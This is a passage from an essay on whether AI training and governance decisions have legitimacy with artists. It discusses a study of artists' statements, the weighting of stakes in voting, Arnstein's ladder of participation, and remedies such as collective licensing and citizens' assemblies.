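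About 94.9% of the artists' statements fell into two topics, one about authenticity and human creativity and the other about AI as a creative collaborator. Fifteen topics, which held 58% of the text chunks, received no statements, including three about copyright or tools for defending artists. All 24 positions on who should own AI-generated work were in the authenticity topic. Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein conclude that public debate turns artists' claims about property and pay into arguments about whether AI art is real art. They warn officials against using media coverage as a guide to what artists want.

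The 94.9% figure is weaker evidence than it seems because the statements follow fixed templates, such as "I agree that AI art models are a threat to art workers". The questions on threat, usefulness and disclosure produced only three possible statements each, so 755 of the 1,259 statements are copies of nine sentences, and the method has to assign identical sentences to the same topic. It also grouped statements with opposite meanings, putting those from artists who thought AI a positive development for art, those who disagreed and those who were unsure into one topic. The method seems to detect subject and tone better than opinion, so it is a poor test of whether public debate ignores particular opinions.

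To check some of this, the researchers compared the artists' statements with 750 short sentences from the public documents, and the two sets stayed almost as far apart as before. Of 38 answers that artists wrote in their own words, 84% fell in the same region as the matching template. These checks make it unlikely that sentence length alone explains the result, though few published sentences would share the templates' wording.

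A simpler finding, which doesn't depend on the templates, is that topics about governance and rights made up 7.5% of the chunks, while topics about the philosophy of creativity made up 38.1%. These shares still depend on the searches, some of which were about exhibitions or DeepDream, an image program that Google released in 2015. The collection favours pages that rank highly on Google and leaves out Reddit and X, where many artists state their demands most directly. The survey dates from 2024 or earlier, before many artists had lost work to AI. At most, the study shows that someone who follows AI art through search results will read much more about creativity than about legal rights. It doesn't show that governments failed to hear artists, and British officials received artists' views directly.

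The third premise is therefore true of most decisions by AI companies and partly true of the law.

### Objections to the argument

The argument for seeking these communities' consent gives a say to people whom a decision deeply affects, whether or not they are typical. Residents under a flight path, for example, can have a say in it without resembling airline passengers. A minister could still reasonably ask why a hostile forum should count for more than a poll of the public. That objection doesn't defeat the argument, but it is right about evidence. People who dislike AI are likelier to join creative communities and to stay, so posts on Bluesky don't show what most artists think.

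However, they need spokespeople who represent the residents, and artists are hard to represent. Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein counted 137 different combinations of answers among the 252 artists. Of the artists who had used AI art models, 30% called AI both a threat and a positive development, compared with 11% of the others. A government that wants to know what artists think should survey a random sample of them confidentially.

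A second objection is that most people keep using AI despite artists' opposition. But people can use a product without approving of how a company made it, and a user who has never heard of LAION can't have approved of its methods. Still, the first premise applies to users too. A strict rule on training could make tools worse or more expensive for a blind person who relies on automatic image descriptions, and she should also have a say. Mass use doesn't cancel the artists' claim, but it does mean that other people have claims too.

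Large rightsholders also often speak for artists but want something different. A games studio may want to license drawings for training when the staff who made them don't. This is a strong objection to treating a deal with publishers or record labels as artists' consent. It also supports the third premise, since a negotiation between a label and an AI company leaves most musicians without a say. In a study with creative workers, *Participatory AI* (2025) found that they looked to unions, professional associations and informal communities to represent them. It warns that such efforts often under-represent freelancers and small studios. In a 2024 survey of game developers cited by Kyi and colleagues, 57% thought unions were important for their industry, but only 23% were in a union or said people at work discussed forming one.

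Developers worry most that giving everyone who supplied data a veto would stop useful work. Hutiri and colleagues point out that one piece of music may involve several singers, a songwriter, a producer, sound engineers and a sampled artist. Suppose a track has six rights holders and each would independently agree to training 80% of the time. All six would agree for only about 26% of tracks.

Whether an artist's veto is defensible depends on what it covers. A right to withhold her own work removes only that work, and experiments by Fan and colleagues suggest that such removals do little harm to small models outside specialist fields such as medicine. A right to stop the whole model would be far harder to defend, because one illustrator could override everyone else affected. Asking artists for permission also takes effort, but an opt-out rule shifts that effort to each artist, who must find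 every copy of her work and object to every developer, though a company with a legal department is better placed to do this.

Finally, some artists oppose AI in public because other artists would punish them if they didn't. This is a reason to distrust displays of unanimity and to let people answer in private, but not to ignore sincere objectors, many of whom have never harassed anyone. Abuse was at least as common in pro-AI forums, and that wouldn't justify denying AI users a say. Any organisation that claims to speak for artists has a duty to hear its members, and it can't claim to have done so if they would lose commissions for admitting they use AI.

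Despite these objections, the argument still supports giving creative communities a say in AI governance. Requiring their consent would need a separate justification, because it would give them a veto. That justification is persuasive for uses of a person's own work, but much less so for AI as a whole.

### Counting heads or weighing stakes

People who agree that artists and users should both have a say can still disagree about how much each person's view should count. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, think that a vote should weigh more the more a decision affects the voter, whereas elections count all votes equally. They draw on the philosophers Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey, who argue that equal votes show equal respect only when people have roughly equal stakes. Otherwise, in their words, "greater stakes will be buried under lesser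 stakes".

Suppose a town of 1,000 people votes on whether companies may train on pictures without permission. Fifty are illustrators who would each lose £4,000 a year, and the other 950 would each gain £100 from cheaper tools. If the town counts each vote equally, the illustrators lose by 950 to 50. If it weighs stakes, the illustrators win, because their total loss of £200,000 is larger than the others' total gain of £95,000. But if the tools were worth £300 to each of the others, their total gain would be £285,000 and the illustrators would lose either way. Weighing stakes helps a small group with a lot to lose, but it doesn't guarantee that they win.

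Giving people a say in proportion to their stakes also raises the question of who measures those stakes. Illustrators would have a reason to exaggerate their losses, and AI companies to exaggerate the benefits. An investor with a billion pounds in an AI company might claim a larger stake than every illustrator in the country. Angell and Huseby reply that the money at risk is a poor measure of an interest, and that what matters is people's control over their own lives. Losing a few thousand pounds can force an illustrator to give up her career.

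Goodin and Ana Tanasoca propose giving each person the same total voting power to divide among the decisions that affect them, so nobody has to judge anyone else's stakes. If everyone had 100 points, each illustrator might spend 60 on training data and each other person 2, so the illustrators would win by 3,000 points to 1,900. But they would have less influence left for schools and taxes. Angell and Huseby object to this trade because they think a person's weight in one decision shouldn't depend on her weight in others.

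No government uses either system for AI, but open consultations unintentionally do something similar. People with more to lose are more likely to reply, so the self-selection that would bias a survey gives officials a very rough idea of how strongly people feel. It is rough because template letters make it easy to reply without feeling strongly, and companies can pursue their interests through lobbying instead.

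### Why the same policy can pass one test and fail another

A decision that lacks input legitimacy may still have output or throughput legitimacy. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, describes output as government for the people, input as government by them and throughput as government with them. She argues that improving one need not weaken the others. The table shows the British plan as if ministers had adopted it.

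| Policy | Input: did people have a say? | Throughput: was the process open and fair? | Output: were the results good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' scraping before 2022 | No, as few artists knew | No notice and no appeal | Useful tools for many, lost work for some |
| British exception with an opt-out | Weak, with 3% of website responses in favour | Fairly good, as officials published options and read replies | Unknown |
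| Compulsory licences in Britain | Strong among those who replied | Fairly good, for the same reason | Unknown, as developers can train abroad |

A company that defends scraping by pointing to its users is appealing to output legitimacy, which rests on good results. An illustrator who replies that nobody asked her is appealing to input legitimacy, which rests on the people affected having a say. Both can be right, and neither argument answers the other. Cheaper pictures can also raise a country's total welfare while leaving illustrators worse off, so a policy can have output legitimacy with the public but not with the people who lose from it.

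The British process would have given the plan some legitimacy, but not enough to outweigh opposition on that scale. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) treats legitimacy as a judgement by the people subject to a power, and argues that governance tools can gain it when representation is credible, ordinary people can understand the reasons, and reviews can change the outcome. By that standard, a government can refuse what artists ask for and keep some legitimacy with them, provided it explains why and gives them a real chance to get the decision changed later.

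### Arnstein's ladder

Any remedy for the lack of input has to specify who gets a say and how much power they have. The best-known scale of that power is the eight-rung ladder in Arnstein's *Ladder of Citizen Participation*, published in 1969 after she advised an American federal programme for poor neighbourhoods. On the bottom two rungs (manipulation and therapy), officials only pretend to involve people. On the next three (informing, consultation and placation), which Arnstein called tokenism, people can hear and speak but officials still make the decision. On the top three (partnership, delegated power and citizen control), people can negotiate, hold most of the decision-making seats or run things themselves.

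One of her examples is a meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, where officials asked 300 residents to raise their hands if they favoured a health clinic. An observer compared it to asking who favours motherhood. In Denver, however, consultation changed a plan. Planners had assumed that poor residents needed lessons in shopping because they used local shops that overcharged them. Residents explained that these shops gave them credit and cashed their cheques, and the planners agreed to set up credit institutions instead.

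*The urban right to AI* (2026) applies the ladder to AI. It places user surveys, one-off consultations and transparency reports on the middle rungs, as tokenism, when they give nobody an enforceable right to influence the outcome. The British consultation's rules put it on the fourth rung, because ministers only had to consider the replies. But its result was closer to Denver's, because ministers dropped their preferred option.

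A higher rung on the ladder isn't always more legitimate, because the ladder measures how much power participants have, not who is missing. If illustrators alone wrote the rules on AI training, they would be on the top rung, but the users and researchers whom the rules also affect would have no say.

| Remedy | Who gets a say | What power it carries | Rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Anyone who replies | Officials must consider the reply | 4, consultation |
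| Citizens' assembly | Residents chosen by lot | Usually advice | 5, placation, or higher if the government promises to act |
| Collective licensing | Members of the society that negotiates | Can bargain over price and terms | 6, partnership |
| Opt-in rule | Each rights holder | Can refuse use of their own work | 8, but only for that work |
| Seats on standards bodies | Delegates of creators' organisations | Advice or a minority of votes | 5, placation |

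### What each remedy would give artists

Members of citizens' assemblies are chosen by lot and hear from experts and campaigners before making recommendations. In 2004 British Columbia asked 160 residents to recommend a voting system, and the government had promised in advance to hold a referendum on their proposal. The proposal won 57.7% of the vote in 2005 but needed 60%. The promise gave the assembly influence, and a government could make a similar promise to an assembly on training data.

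A randomly selected assembly of 100 people would contain about one member of any profession that makes up 1% of the population, so artists would mostly take part as witnesses. That suits a decision that affects everyone, but the decision could easily go against artists. *Democratising AI* (2023) argues that such methods aim for people to accept the process as fair and well considered, even if some disagree with the decision.

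Collective licensing gives creators more bargaining power. In September 2025 the Swedish music society STIM began offering AI companies a licence on behalf of its songwriters, composers and publishers. The Nordic countries have also used "extended" licences since the 1960s, in which a society's agreement covers non-members unless they object. This solves the problem of licensing a track with six rights holders, but it still requires non-members to opt out. Most fan artists and many illustrators don't belong to such a society.

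An opt-in rule lets artists decide whether their work is used to train AI, but it does almost nothing to protect them from competition, because clients can still replace them with a model trained only on licensed work. Artists who mainly fear losing work may gain more from union contracts like the Hollywood writers'.

Standards bodies can have a lot of influence because they decide what counts as a valid opt-out. Anyone may take part in the Internet Engineering Task Force's work on AI Preferences, but an engineer can do so as part of her job, while an illustrator has to give up paid work. The European Union came close to trying out seats for creators when it prepared a code of practice for companies with general-purpose models. Nearly 1,000 participants, including creators' organisations, could comment on drafts in 2024 and 2025 but could not decide the text, which independent experts appointed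 by the European Commission wrote. After the code was published in July 2025, a large coalition of European creative organisations complained that it failed to protect their members' rights.

### Voters who could stop a data centre

People who live near proposed AI data centres have sometimes had much more power than online creative communities. In November 2026, some American communities held votes on data centres, which gave opponents a formal veto.

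The residents had an advantage mainly because a data centre needs a physical site, and the local authority there already has a list of voters and the power to restrict building before it starts. How strongly the residents felt mattered little. An AI developer can copy an illustrator's pictures from another country without her knowledge, and no authority keeps a list of the people whose work is in the data. The residents also didn't need to show that AI was bad or stop using it themselves.

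Their veto is an imperfect model of legitimacy. People elsewhere who would have used the data centre had no vote, and neither did people in the next county, where the company may build instead. Under the all-affected principle, some of them were also entitled to a say.

Artists could still copy part of the arrangement. A collecting society or union could ballot its members before signing any training licence and treat the result as binding. It already has a membership list, and the vote would come before the copying. Members who wanted the money and members who wanted no part in AI would have to debate the question and vote, and those who lost could keep their own work out. The ballot would not reach artists who belong to no organisation or bind a developer who copied the work anyway.
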